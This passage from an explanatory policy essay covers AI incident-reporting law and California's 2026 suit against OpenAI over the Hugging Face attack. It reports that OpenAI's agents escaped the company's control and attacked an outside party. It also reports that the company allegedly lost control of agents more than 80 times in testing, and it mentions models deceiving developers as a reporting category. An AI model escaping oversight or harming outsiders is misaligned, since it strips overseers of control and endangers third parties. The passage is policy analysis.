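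State laws do not fill the gap. California, New York and Illinois require developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents", but Arnold and Llerena argue in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026) that the Hugging Face break-in may not have qualified. Three of the four categories of incident require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth applies only when a model deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena recommend a broader duty that includes unreleased models, and would allow more time to report most events so that companies can deal with the problem first. The extra time is sensible for reports to a government, but a victim needs at least a short warning immediately.

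A duty to warn also can't replace a line for incoming calls, because operators can only warn people about incidents they have noticed. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI on 16 November 2026, cites OpenAI's account that it learned it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack.

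### What California argues OpenAI owed outsiders

In that complaint, Attorney General Rob Bonta argues that businesses, governments and the public should not have to "bear the cost of protecting themselves" from AI companies' unsafe experiments. By this argument, OpenAI had obligations to people who had never used its products. Bonta alleges public nuisance, a legal claim against activities that endanger the community at large, and accuses the company of misleading the public about its safeguards. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Boone (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the suit appears to single it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. The court has not yet ruled.

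Outsiders may also have an interest in incidents they never heard about. Bonta alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly reported 27 such incidents, according to YAC News' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face AI agent attack* (2026). Some of the more than 80 incidents may have affected nobody outside the company.

The state wants the two defendants, OpenAI's foundation and its business, to each pay a penalty of $2,500 per violation. If a court counted 80 violations by each, the total would be $400,000, little more than the yearly cost of one staffed post. More importantly, the state also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the practices and a judge to order changes to them. Those changes could include a staffed line for outsiders, although Bonta mainly criticizes weak safeguards, poor monitoring and a lack of openness.
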